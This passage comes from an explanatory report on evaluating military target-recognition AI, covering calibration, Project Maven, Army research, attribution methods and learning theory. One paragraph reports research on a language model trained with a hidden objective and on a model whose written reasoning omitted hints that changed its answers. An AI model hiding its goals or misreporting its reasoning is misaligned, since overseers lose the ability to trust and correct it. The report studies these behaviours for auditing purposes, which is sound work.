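Developers can often correct general overconfidence by scaling all the scores down. But a low calibration error doesn't make a model good. Since 1% of the 10,000 vehicles are armoured, a model that gave every vehicle a 1% chance of being armoured would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would never find a tank. Errors can also cancel inside a band. If half the labels in the 80% band come from sunny pictures and are right 95% of the time, and half come from snowy ones and are right 65% of the time, the gap is zero. The calibration error would not show that the scout was underconfident on sunny pictures and overconfident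 on snowy ones.

### Scoring by condition

A test score estimates how well the model will do on pictures like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Snow can cause a shift by changing the background, an enemy can cause one by welding a steel cage over each turret, and so can a move from farmland to a town where tanks make up less of the traffic. Mathematicians can derive guarantees about future errors from held-out test data, but the standard ones assume no such shift.

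An average over the whole test set makes the problem hard to see. Here is how a model with a detection rate of exactly 95% might have earned it:

| Condition | Armoured vehicles | Detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 900 | 887 | 98.6% |
| Dust | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| Night | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| Snow | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The 95% mostly reflects how many of the pictures were taken in good weather. Night and snow are outside the scout's operating envelope, and a builder can learn from a table like this that they should be. Dust is a harder problem because the envelope includes farm tracks in dry weather, where tracked vehicles throw up a lot of it. The model detects 97% of vehicles in the clear and dusty pictures combined, so it passes, but in a dry August with half the vehicles in dust it would detect about 85%.

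The bottom rows are also based on very few vehicles. With 8 detections out of 20, the true detection rate in snow could plausibly be anything from about 19% to 64%. The test gives good reason to worry about the model's performance in snow but doesn't establish how poor it is.

Smith and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for any group of data that matters to the mission or is scarce. They also recommend statistical tests that compare the training data with samples from the place where the model will work. For the scout, that could mean driving the route with a camera and comparing the brightness and colours of the new pictures with those of the training pictures. Such a test can show that the pictures differ but not whether the difference affects the model, and a difference nobody thought to measure may affect it more.

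Their paper includes a scheme for grading the risk in evaluating a model. The risk gets the lowest grade only if, among other things, the developers understand the environment well and have representative data from it. It gets the middle grade if the environment changes so much that such data are hard to obtain. Most battlefields change that much, so a military model will rarely deserve the lowest grade, however careful its developers have been. Even within one condition, the model's average performance may not be very reassuring. The Department of Defense warns that the errors of learned models often include extreme outliers, and that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. An enemy can look for small changes that have this effect.

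### Project Maven's accuracy

Few armed forces publish how well their recognition models work, let alone how performance varies with the weather. Project Maven is a partial exception, mostly because journalists have reported on it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that early in the project the algorithms labelled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses in 2017 and mistook rocks for buildings in Afghanistan a year later.

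The early numbers seem to conflict. UAS Vision republished a 2017 account of the first trials, in which the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after a little over a week and some software updates. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. These could both be true, because a system can label most real objects correctly while most of its reports are false, as the scout's 95% and 32% show. We can't be sure without knowing what each source counted.

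The figures by place and weather are more useful. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was closer to 60% and dropped to 30% in snow. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* repeated these figures. Bloomberg's report dates from about February 2024, when OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised it.

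The 60% average would have misled anyone planning a winter operation. If a quarter of the pictures had been snowy, for example, Maven would have needed to score 70% on the others to average 60%, so the average would have been too high for snow and too low for the other pictures. The comparison with soldiers is also incomplete without the soldiers' score in snow and false-alarm rates for both Maven and the soldiers.

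Retraining helped the models, which were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in February 2022, as Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). American staff gathered new satellite pictures, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and had models retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks trying to reach Kyiv. By May, Kraus writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and passed 267 on its busiest day.

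Sadler had thought the Army could not sustain this upkeep, but in Ukraine the Americans did, with help by telephone from some of the world's largest software companies. However, they could only collect the right pictures once the tanks were on the road, and a team in such a hurry would be tempted to test the new model on the same column it was trained on. Tanks also changed during the war, and the algorithms had trouble with those that had lost their turrets. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, it would produce 160 false reports over the roughly 16 square kilometres within 800 m of the scout's 10 km route. Detecting objects in satellite pictures is harder than detecting them with a camera on the ground, though. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told The Cipher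 Brief, in *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, that an object of interest fills about 0.02% of the view.

Maven was useful at these error rates because people checked its detections before anyone fired. The scout's commander may have only the soldiers in the column to do this checking.

Bloomberg's 30% figure for snow dates from early 2024 and is probably a poor guide to the current models. NGA, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, now has many models tailored to different situations instead of one, according to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. That is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it gives testers more models to test, and somebody has to pick the right one. In August 2024 Whitworth announced a request for data labelling worth more than $700 million, as Breaking Defense reported in *NGA slates $700M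 for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA lists accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance among the objectives Maven has helped with, but gives no figures that could replace Bloomberg's.

NGA has also begun to accredit models. In a pilot announced in September 2024, reviewers examine how a programme developed and tested its model, and how robust those procedures are (NGA, 2024). By May 2026 the agency was inviting companies to put their computer-vision models through a 90-day version of the process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation may help a company win contracts, but a buyer would still want to see the model's score under each condition and the number of pictures each score is based on.

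## Army research into why a model behaves as it does

A table of scores by condition can show that the scout's model finds only 40% of armoured vehicles in snow, but not why. The model may have had too few training photographs with white backgrounds, in which case more of them would help. Or it may rely on the outline of the tracks, which snow hides, and more photographs wouldn't help. In the Army, research into such causes falls mostly to ARL.

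### The laboratory and its partners

ARL employs its own scientists and also funds outside work, much of it through collaborative research alliances, in which Army laboratories, companies and universities work on a shared problem. According to Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning*, the main budget line for alliances held about $58 million in both 2024 and 2025. The request for 2026 was about half that, mostly because the Army had moved some projects to another line. One alliance, which supported both of the results described below, studies the "Internet of Battlefield Things", the many networked sensors and devices that ARL expects on future battlefields.

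ARL also asks outsiders what it should study. Glaz, Piekarski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Complex and Uncertain Worlds in Physical, Social, and Virtual Realms*, report on four meetings, each with 30 to 40 invited experts, mainly from universities and industry. Sadler, who complained that summer about the lack of a predictive theory, co-wrote the report. Participants in the meeting on learning from complex data identified trust in AI as a major gap and warned that soldiers who lost trust in a system would resist using it. Glaz and colleagues recommended an Army-led programme to quantify the verification of adaptive algorithms and to communicate an AI's conclusions to soldiers "with trust and understanding". A separate meeting covered measuring uncertainty. ARL has since produced more results on quantification than on understanding.

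### What the National Academies found

Panels from the National Academies regularly inspect ARL's research, and one spent three days in July 2017 reviewing its work on intelligent vehicles. The *2017-2018 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (National Academies, 2019) says that ARL increasingly combined theory, experiment and computation, but needed to consider all three formally in every project. It also told ARL to build models of the basic phenomena it was studying wherever it wasn't already, because experiments alone produce only a record of results, such as the scout's 90 vehicles out of 100.

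The panel also found it hard to tell how good ARL's algorithms were, because the researchers had no common benchmarks. It pointed out that detecting a dancer's dark silhouette against a white background is a very different problem from finding snipers in noisy grey video of a city. In one project, a tracked robot learned to steer on different surfaces. The panel asked for a comparison with the best conventional controller, to see whether the learning gave any advantage. It wanted researchers to state the fundamental limits of their methods, and it expected tests on real robots to reveal problems that would need new theory.

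A National Academies panel reviewed the laboratory's AI and robotics work again in September 2023. Its report, *2023 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024), is mostly complimentary. The report rates the work on perception and sensor data as equal to that of leading universities. Four of the five robot demonstrations worked. In the research on learning and reasoning, the panel found good examples of strong theory, though mainly on posters, and of appropriate experiments in the talks. It urged the laboratory to integrate its theoretical, computational and hardware projects better.

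A project on game theory for teams of robots did not state its simplifying assumptions, so the panel could not judge whether the results would apply outside the mathematics. Another project aimed to make robot navigation more robust but reported how long the robot took, which does not measure robustness. The panel also warned that some in-house AI research risked becoming dated, although in a couple of cases its members knew of newer work that nobody had presented, some of it by the same scientists.

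The panel wrote that "explanation capabilities are currently understudied at ARL." It found that researchers used the word "explanation" inconsistently, which it considered common throughout the field. One language project studied tokenization, the step that cuts text into pieces for a model to process. The project's stated goal was better explainability, but the panel said this did not follow directly from the work. The panel suggested centralising basic research on explanation so that individual projects could draw on it.

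The panel was thinking mainly of explanations for users, such as a vehicle explaining why it went silent after being out of contact. A tester needs a more demanding kind of explanation, one that identifies the cause accurately enough to predict the next failure. The panel also relied on what ARL chose to present over three days, so it may have missed relevant work. The National Academies' *2024 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2025) covers other parts of the laboratory, including its network, cyber and computational sciences. ARL's more recent displays still emphasise teamwork between soldiers and robots, as Vance (2026) reports in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*.

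### How attribution works

An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Take a network so small that its "tank" score is

F = 3t + 2tr

where t is the brightness of a pixel on the turret and r the brightness of a pixel on the road, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If both pixels are white, F is 5. If both are black, F is 0. An attribution method has to divide those 5 points between the two pixels.

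A common method, integrated gradients, starts with the black picture and brightens both pixels together until they reach their final values. Along the way it measures how steeply the score depends on each. When both pixels have brightness a, the slope is 3 + 2a for the turret and 2a for the road. Averaged from a = 0 to a = 1, the slopes are 4 and 1. Each pixel's brightness has changed by 1, so the turret gets 4 points and the road gets 1. In general, the attribution of pixel j is

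A_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + a(x − b))/∂x_j da

where x is the picture, b is the starting picture (the baseline), and x_j and b_j are the brightness of pixel j in each. The attributions add up to the difference between the two pictures' scores. Software usually displays them as a heat map, with the highest-scoring pixels glowing over the photograph.

Even when the attributions in a heat map are calculated correctly, an engineer cannot tell from them what will happen when the road disappears. Blackening only the road pixel lowers the score from 5 to 3, a loss of 2 points, although the road's attribution was 1. Blackening only the turret pixel loses all 5 points, although its attribution was 4. The losses are larger than the attributions because the term 2tr falls to zero when either pixel is black, while integrated gradients splits the term's value between the two pixels.

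### A confidence score built on attribution

A neural network's 96% confidence may not be reliable, as the calibration figures for the scout's model showed. In 2019 Jha, Raj and colleagues from ARL, the research institute SRI International and two universities proposed a different way to measure confidence, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*. They reasoned that a trustworthy label should stay the same when the picture changes slightly. Testing this with random changes is inefficient, because a photograph has many thousands of pixels and most of them hardly affect the label. The method therefore uses attributions, which estimate each pixel's influence on the label, to choose which pixels to change.

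The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution A_j of every pixel for the label that the model chose.
2. Turn the attributions into probabilities: P_j = |A_j / x_j| / Σ_k |A_k / x_k|. The ratio A_j / x_j approximates how sensitive the score is to pixel j when the baseline is black.
3. Make S altered copies of the picture, resetting pixel j to the baseline with probability P_j.
4. Run the model on all the copies and count those that keep the original label. The confidence is c = S_same / S.

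Suppose a picture from the scout has three regions, each with a brightness of 0.5. Their attributions are 1.9 for the turret, 1.7 for the tracks and 1.4 for the road. Dividing by 0.5 gives 3.8, 3.4 and 2.8, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. Suppose also that the model reports a tank whenever the turret is visible. In 1,000 altered copies, the turret goes black in about 380. The other 620 or so keep the label, so the confidence is about 620 / 1,000 = 0.62.

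That 0.62 is the share of altered copies that kept their label, but a commander could easily misread it as a 62% chance that the object is a tank. Its sampling error is about three percentage points with 1,000 copies, or ten with 100. Each copy requires another run of the model, so at 25 frames a second and 1,000 copies per frame, the scout would need 25,000 extra runs every second. The scout could reduce the number of runs by checking only the pictures in which the model had reported a tank, but then the check would never catch a tank the model had missed.

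The method works particularly well against the printed patches that an enemy might put in front of a camera. Jha and colleagues show a photograph of a yawl, a small sailing boat, that a network labelled "banana" because of such a patch. When they masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the label often changed back to "yawl". Masking the same share of pixels in the original photograph did not change its label. They observed that wrong labels often depend on a small group of pixels, so masking a few of these changes the label. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster on the same research, reports that masking 0.4% of the attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on patched images.

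Jha and colleagues also tested the metric on pictures unlike the training data. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave a digit-reading network pictures of clothes and of printed letters as well. The network has to label a shirt as some digit, so a useful confidence score should be low. The share of pictures that scored above 0.85 was:

| Pictures | Share with confidence above 0.85 |
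|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 70% |
| Letters | 26% |
| Clothes | 19% |

When researchers rotated images of digits by up to 50 degrees, accuracy and confidence fell together. Among 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, most of those with patches designed to fool the model received low confidence scores.

The metric clearly separates familiar pictures from strange ones, but not well enough to serve as an alarm by itself. If the network received 950 digits and 50 pictures of clothes, and an operator rejected everything that scored 0.85 or less, the operator would catch about 40 of the pictures of clothes but also reject 285 digits. Only about one rejection in eight would be correct. The scout's builder would have to measure the same rates on tanks and tractors before choosing a threshold.

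The NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper, published the referees' reports (NeurIPS, 2019). One referee warned that an attacker who knew about the attributions could design images that would receive high confidence scores. Jha and colleagues accept that such attacks are possible but argue that fooling both the model and the metric is harder than fooling the model alone. Another referee noted that, with an all-black baseline, a black pixel always has an attribution of zero. The method would therefore give no weight to the blackest parts of a dark tank in shadow.

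The same referee was not convinced that the metric did better than Platt scaling, an ordinary way to calibrate a model using held-out pictures. The metric's advantage is that it needs neither those pictures nor the training data. This may not help developers much, since they nearly always have a held-out set. The metric looks more valuable to government testers who receive a finished model without its data, though they would still need enough access to the model's internals to compute gradients.

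The U.S. Army's *Army researchers measure reliability, confidence for next-gen AI* (2020) describes plans to use the metric in command and control, precision fire and decision support. ARL was also working with the test and evaluation community on packaged software to measure the confidence of various algorithms. That year Fernandes, Raj and colleagues applied the metric to detecting faked videos, according to the bibliography of CPS-VO, a research network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* later proposed using it as a guard that checks a model's outputs during operation. It adds that someone would have to justify assuming that the attributions are accurate, and that a system would probably need a separate guard to check whether its environment was still suitable. There is no public sign that the metric is used in a fielded Army system.

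### Combining many uncertain sensors

The scout might carry a microphone as well as a camera, and exchange reports with a drone overhead. The U.S. Army's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (August 2021) described research from the same alliance on managing uncertainty in such networks. Tarek Abdelzaher, the alliance's academic leader, contrasted them with old radar screens, on which operators knew what a dot meant. A network that fuses many signals may label something a tank because of patterns no operator would recognise, and it may not be clear how certain the label is.

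A short calculation shows why the uncertainty needs managing. With the earlier figures (one vehicle in a hundred armoured, a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate), a report from the camera alone has a 32% chance of being right. Now add a microphone that reports 80% of tanks and 5% of other vehicles. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the odds that the vehicle is a tank after both report one are

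(1/99) × (0.95/0.02) × (0.80/0.05) = 7.7

which is a probability of 88%. But suppose the mistakes coincide, because the tractors that look like tanks are the same large, noisy ones that sound like tanks. In the worst case every tractor that fools the camera also fools the microphone, and the second report adds almost nothing. The probability stays near 32%, while software that assumes independence displays 88%.

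War makes this worse. The Army's account mentions destroyed equipment, broken communication links and sensors that an enemy has infiltrated to supply bad data. If an enemy could make the microphone report a tank every time, the microphone's reports would carry no information, and the software would have to ignore them.

The underlying conference paper, *On Uncertainty and Robustness in Large-Scale Intelligent Data Fusion Systems* (Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, October 2020), sets out a framework for reasoning about where uncertainty comes from, how to represent it and how to reduce its effects. It also considers how to divide the work among people, conventional algorithms and learned models so that a mission can succeed despite the remaining uncertainty. In the scout's case, the software might send a doubtful detection to a soldier with binoculars instead of giving it a precise but unfounded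 percentage.

The Army presented this as training networks to be correct when they report high confidence. That is a good aim, but the announcement gives no figures for how often they were. A framework can help engineers remember to ask whether two sensors fail together, but they still have to measure whether that happens.

The 2023 National Academies panel noted that ARL's progress on fusing information had long been slow, but praised its newer work on reasoning with uncertain models as a leading result in its specialist field. The panel also saw an opportunity for ARL to combine more than two kinds of sensor data, because few outside researchers had access to such a variety.

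### Testing an explanation

A commander can use a measure of uncertainty to decide when not to rely on a report, but an engineer who wants to fix the model needs to know the cause of its behavior. Besides attribution, engineers have two main ways to look for that cause. They can run the model on counterfactual inputs, which are copies of an input with one thing changed, such as the same tank on a different background. They can also intervene on the model's internal parts by changing the numbers inside the network while it is running. Counterfactual inputs are the most practical for many government testers, because they only require permission to run the model.

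Suppose most of the scout's training photographs of tanks show them on roads, and the heat maps highlight the road surface. The developers suspect that the model detects roads instead of vehicles, but they can't tell from the heat maps whether they are right. The model might use the road directly, or a pale road surface might make the outline of the tracks easier to detect.

To test the suspicion, the developers change the road and check whether the model's behaviour changes as their explanation predicts. They take 200 scenes and edit each one to make four versions, with a tank or a tractor, on a road or on grass. The model might report armour in these shares of the pictures:

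| | On a road | On grass |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 96% | 52% |
| Tractor | 31% | 2% |

Moving the vehicle to grass changes the model's results, and so does swapping the tank for a tractor, so the model uses both the road and the vehicle. The claim that it detects roads instead of vehicles is therefore wrong, although the developers were right to worry. The road raises the detection rate for tanks by 44 percentage points and the false alarm rate for tractors by 29 points.

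Edited pictures can mislead a model, just as synthetic ones can. The developers should therefore cut a tank out and paste it back onto its original road. If detection falls from 96% to 70%, the editing is responsible for much of the change. They should also replace something that should not matter, such as the clouds, and check that the results stay the same.

With access to the network's internals, they can look for values that rise when a road is in the picture. They then run the model on pictures of tanks on roads, replacing those values with the ones recorded from the same tanks on grass. If the road affects the output through these values, detection should drop from 96% towards 52%. If it stays at 96%, they have probably found the wrong values, or the network also holds the same information elsewhere.

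The most useful check takes place outdoors. In an area where a quarter of the tanks are on roads and the rest on grass, the model should detect

0.25 × 96% + 0.75 × 52% = 63%

The developers write that number down before the trial. If the scout then finds 61 of 100 tanks, the developers have good reason to believe the explanation. If it finds 90, something is wrong with the explanation or with the edited pictures. They can also retrain the model with more photographs of tanks on grass and repeat the experiment. The gap between the two columns should then shrink.

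### The network that learned the weather

People who teach machine learning often tell a story about this kind of mistake. In the story, the US Army trained a network to tell photographs of forests with tanks from photographs of forests without them. It worked perfectly, even on pictures the developers had held back, but failed on new ones. Somebody eventually noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

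The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart told a version of the story in 1992, and other versions reverse the weather or involve a different army. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of them, found no original report of the experiment, and concluded that the story was probably an urban legend. None of the Army research described here supports it either.

Image classifiers have made this kind of mistake. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a classifier had learned to recognise horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared on many horse photographs in its training data. They found this with attribution, then tested it by adding the notice to a picture of a sports car, which the classifier labelled a horse. This is better evidence than the tank story because other researchers can check the experiment.

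### Do explanations predict failures?

The horse example shows that an explanation can help researchers find a specific failure. How often this works is less clear, especially when nobody already suspects what is wrong.

Anthropic, an AI company, ran an experiment on that question in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and they discovered the objective using methods that drew on both. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. This is some of the more direct evidence that looking inside a model helps, but the experiment doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed alone, because the successful teams also had the training data. The same methods also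 might not work on a tank detector.

Another of the company's experiments that year showed that a model's explanation of its answer can mislead. Researchers slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out its reasoning before answering, but that reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of these cases. In the rest, the reasoning could seem plausible but left out what had actually changed the answer.

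Even an accurate explanation can make people too trusting. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A heat map highlighting a turret could have this effect on the scout's commander. Before putting heat maps on the commander's screen, testers could show soldiers true and false reports, with and without the maps, and count how many false ones they reject.

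### DARPA's research agenda

In June 2026 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, published *AI Forge*, an agenda for university researchers that treats much of this as unsolved. The agenda draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence organisations. DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and plans to update the agenda every six months.

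DARPA says many current methods provide only correlational insight, such as "this feature mattered". A heat map of the road is an example. DARPA considers recent academic work on causes promising, but wants methods that others can test and that let operators predict how a model will behave, including under stress. The scout's 63% forecast is a simple example of such a prediction, for one model and one suspected cause. Nobody has a dependable way to make these predictions for every cause that matters, including those the developers haven't thought of.

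Explanation also takes too much expert labour. The road experiment needed 800 edited pictures, and the developers would have to repeat at least some of it after retraining. DARPA therefore wants automated systems that produce explanations suited to different users. A mechanic might need to know that the lens was dirty, while a tester would want to know how dirt affects the detection rate. DARPA also wants these systems to keep checking that their explanations are true. The agenda warns that automation without such checks could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and dangerous over-trust.

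Some failures build up over many steps. A scout vehicle that misses a tank at the ninth kilometre may have gone wrong at the second, when it misjudged its position and began watching the wrong side of the road. DARPA asks for ways to trace such failures through continuous monitoring and reliable records, without access to a model's internals.

The remaining interpretability challenge is about AI agents, which set goals, make plans, use software tools and update a memory as they go. An investigator has to explain a whole sequence of actions instead of a single label. If the scout left its route, waited ten minutes behind a barn and then reported the road clear, a heat map of its last photograph would explain very little. The investigator would need to reconstruct the planner's goal and the information it had at each point, then change one of them in a replay and see whether the scout still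 went behind the barn.

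## Predicting performance from theory

The developers had to edit 800 pictures before they could forecast a 63% detection rate for the scout, and their forecast covered only one suspected cause. They would rather calculate the rate from the network's design and training photographs, as radar engineers calculate range. Nobody can do that yet for a network like the scout's, but mathematicians can prove some things about a finished network's errors, and researchers can predict others from observed regularities.

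### What 10,000 fresh pictures prove

Suppose testers run the finished model on 10,000 pictures that weren't used to develop it, and it gets 5% of them wrong. Its true error, p, is the share it would get wrong in an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits how far p is likely to be from the measured 5%.

Give each picture a score of 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The measured error m is the average of n such scores. The proof has three steps:

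1. For m to exceed p by ε or more, the sum of the differences (score − p) must reach nε. For any positive number s, that means e^(s × sum) must reach e^(snε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level. So the chance is at most the average of e^(s × sum), divided by e^(snε).
2. If the pictures are independent, that average is a product of n smaller averages, one for each picture. Hoeffding showed that each is at most e^(s²/8) when scores lie between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε).
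3. This holds for every s, so we can pick the s that gives the lowest limit, which is 4ε. The limit becomes e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to the chance that m is too low, so the two together give

P(|m − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 20,000) = 0.0136

The true error is therefore between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With the 4,000 pictures in the scout's own test set, the margin would be 2.1 percentage points. The proof does not depend on how the model works, so it would apply equally to a soldier with binoculars.

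The margin is valid only if the pictures are independent, and frames from the same film are not. If the 10,000 frames come from 40 films, the testers can safely treat each film's average error as one score, but the sample size is then 40 and the margin is 21 percentage points.

The proof also does not cover pictures from a different source. Suppose 5% of the test pictures show snow, and the model gets 60% of those wrong but only 2.1% of the rest. Its overall error is 5%, but in January, when every picture shows snow, its error is 60%. Testing a million pictures from the original mixture would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but the estimate would still be about 5%.

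A weaker guarantee still holds if someone can put an upper bound on how much has changed. If nine-tenths of the new pictures are like the old ones, the error is at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, plus the margin, even if the model gets every unfamiliar picture wrong. After a distribution shift as large as the first heavy snowfall, though, the only guaranteed limit on the error is 100%.

### Why counting parameters doesn't work

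Developers can't apply the same calculation to the training pictures, because training selected the network for doing well on them. Classical learning theory deals with this by asking for a guarantee that covers every network training might have selected. With k candidates, the chance that at least one measured error is misleading is at most k times as large, so the margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

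For 50 candidates and 10,000 pictures, this is about 2 points, only slightly worse than for one candidate because k appears inside a logarithm.

Training chooses from many more than 50. A network with 10 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, could be any of 2^320,000,000 networks. With a million training photographs, the margin is

√(320,000,000 × 0.693 / 2,000,000) = 10.5

So the true error is within 1,050 percentage points of the training error. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous, because two error rates can't differ by more than 100 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 11 billion photographs.

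More refined bounds replace the number of networks with the VC dimension, the largest number of pictures that networks of one design can label in every possible way. The VC dimension also tends to grow with the number of parameters, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) note in *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that such bounds are vacuous for networks with billions of parameters. This is because a guarantee for every possible network has to cover those that merely memorised their training pictures, and a large design includes many of these.

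Zhu, Alur and Kang get a useful bound by counting the bits needed to describe what training changed. They start with a language model of four billion parameters and train it further on problems whose answers a program can mark. The original model is fixed in advance, so only the changes count. With 500,000 problems and a margin of 10 points, the formula above allows about 14,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes. To keep the changes to a few kilobytes, they train a "teacher" with no size limit, train a tiny set of changes to imitate it, and then round those changes to a few levels.

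The guaranteed accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries is within 6–11% of the compressed model's training accuracy and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. This is a real advance on 1,050 points, but the guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. The scout's builder would gain little from it, because they can get a margin of 2.1 points from 4,000 held-out pictures.

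*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) argues that a loose theoretical bound has no practical meaning as a certificate. It proposes that a supplier instead prove it has correctly calculated a number that tends to be lower in models that do well on new data. This could help a government that receives a model without its training data. However, the certificate proves only that the calculation is correct, and the link between the number and future errors is still supported only by experiments.

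### Scaling laws

Sadler had no equation in 2018 for what happens when developers double the number of training photographs. Researchers now have one, of a sort. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe how the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, falls along a predictable curve as developers add data, computation or parameters. When data is the limiting factor, the simplest form of the curve is

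L = k n^(−α)

where n is the number of training examples, and k and α are constants that developers find by experiment. Suppose the scout's loss is 0.20 with 10,000 photographs and 0.10 with 100,000. Ten times the data halved the loss, so α is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. With a million photographs the loss should be about 0.05, and each doubling should reduce it by about 19%.

That prediction can save a company from paying for a large training run that won't help enough. But the exponent in the radar equation comes from geometry, while developers have to train several networks to find α. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no existing framework can reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks, although recent work has made some progress.

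The law also predicts average loss, which can keep falling while the model still misses most of the tanks in snow. Developers could fit a separate curve for snow, but they would need many snowy pictures, and with those they could test the model directly.

Testers also can't tell from a smooth fall in loss when a system will become able to do a particular job. Suppose the scout must choose correctly at ten junctions to finish a route. If it gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes 11% of routes. At 90% it finishes 35%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Testers who recorded only completed routes might think the ability had appeared suddenly. Some researchers think this kind of scoring explains why some abilities of large language models seem to appear suddenly. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), a workshop at the major machine-learning conference ICML, still cited the dispute as a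 sign of how little anyone can predict.

### The case for a theory of deep learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), a paper by fourteen researchers, concedes that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, which was Sadler's complaint. But it argues that a theory is emerging, and points to five lines of research. It calls the theory "learning mechanics" because, like mechanics in physics, the theory would describe how a system moves, in this case through the space of possible parameters.

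The training of some simplified networks can be calculated exactly. If developers remove the step that replaces negative values with zero, a network's layers only multiply and add. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for training such networks, under simplifying assumptions about the data and starting parameters. They found that the networks learn the strongest correlations first. If roads correlated three times as strongly with the label "tank" as the outline of the tracks did, such a network would learn to use roads about three times as fast as the outline. That may help explain how a detector comes to rely on roads, but the scout's network does replace negative values with zero, so its builder can't use Saxe's solution to calculate what it will learn.

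Other researchers study infinitely large networks, much as physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. They found that an infinitely wide network can learn in two different ways, depending on how its developers scale its output. Either its internal features hardly change during training, or it develops new ones to suit the data, as useful networks do. Many theorists assume that real networks approximate infinite ones, but nobody has proved this. The scout's network has to run on a small vehicle's computer, so it is probably further from infinite than most.

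Scaling laws belong to a third line of research, which looks for simple empirical laws. Another such law concerns the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises on either side of a minimum. If the loss is a parabola with curvature λ and the step size is η, each training step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In experiments that use all the training data at every step, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, and theorists can now predict the path of the parameters quite closely. Sadler wanted this kind of agreement between theory and measurement, but a tester needs a theory that predicts how often a system will miss a tank.

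The research closest to practical use is on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the step size. Theorists worked out how to adjust a network's design so that the best step size for a small network remains nearly the best for a large one. The scout's builder could save money by tuning a small network and using the same settings for the large one, but would still not know how many tanks the large one would find.

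Finally, networks of different designs often behave alike. Image generators built in different ways can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise, and many networks develop similar internal representations. If tank detectors are similar in these ways, an explanation that testers confirmed for one version might still hold after retraining. A second detector from another company might miss the same tanks as the first, which would make it a poor backup. But nobody knows how widely the similarity holds, and some of it depends on how researchers measure it.

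A formula from a team led by SueYeon Chung, featured in the Kempner Institute's *Research Roundup* (2026), is closer to what a tester would like to calculate. It gives a network's error on new examples from the number of training samples and four geometric properties of the network's internal representations. To predict the scout's error in snow, though, testers would presumably have to measure those properties on snowy pictures.

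### Objections to the theory

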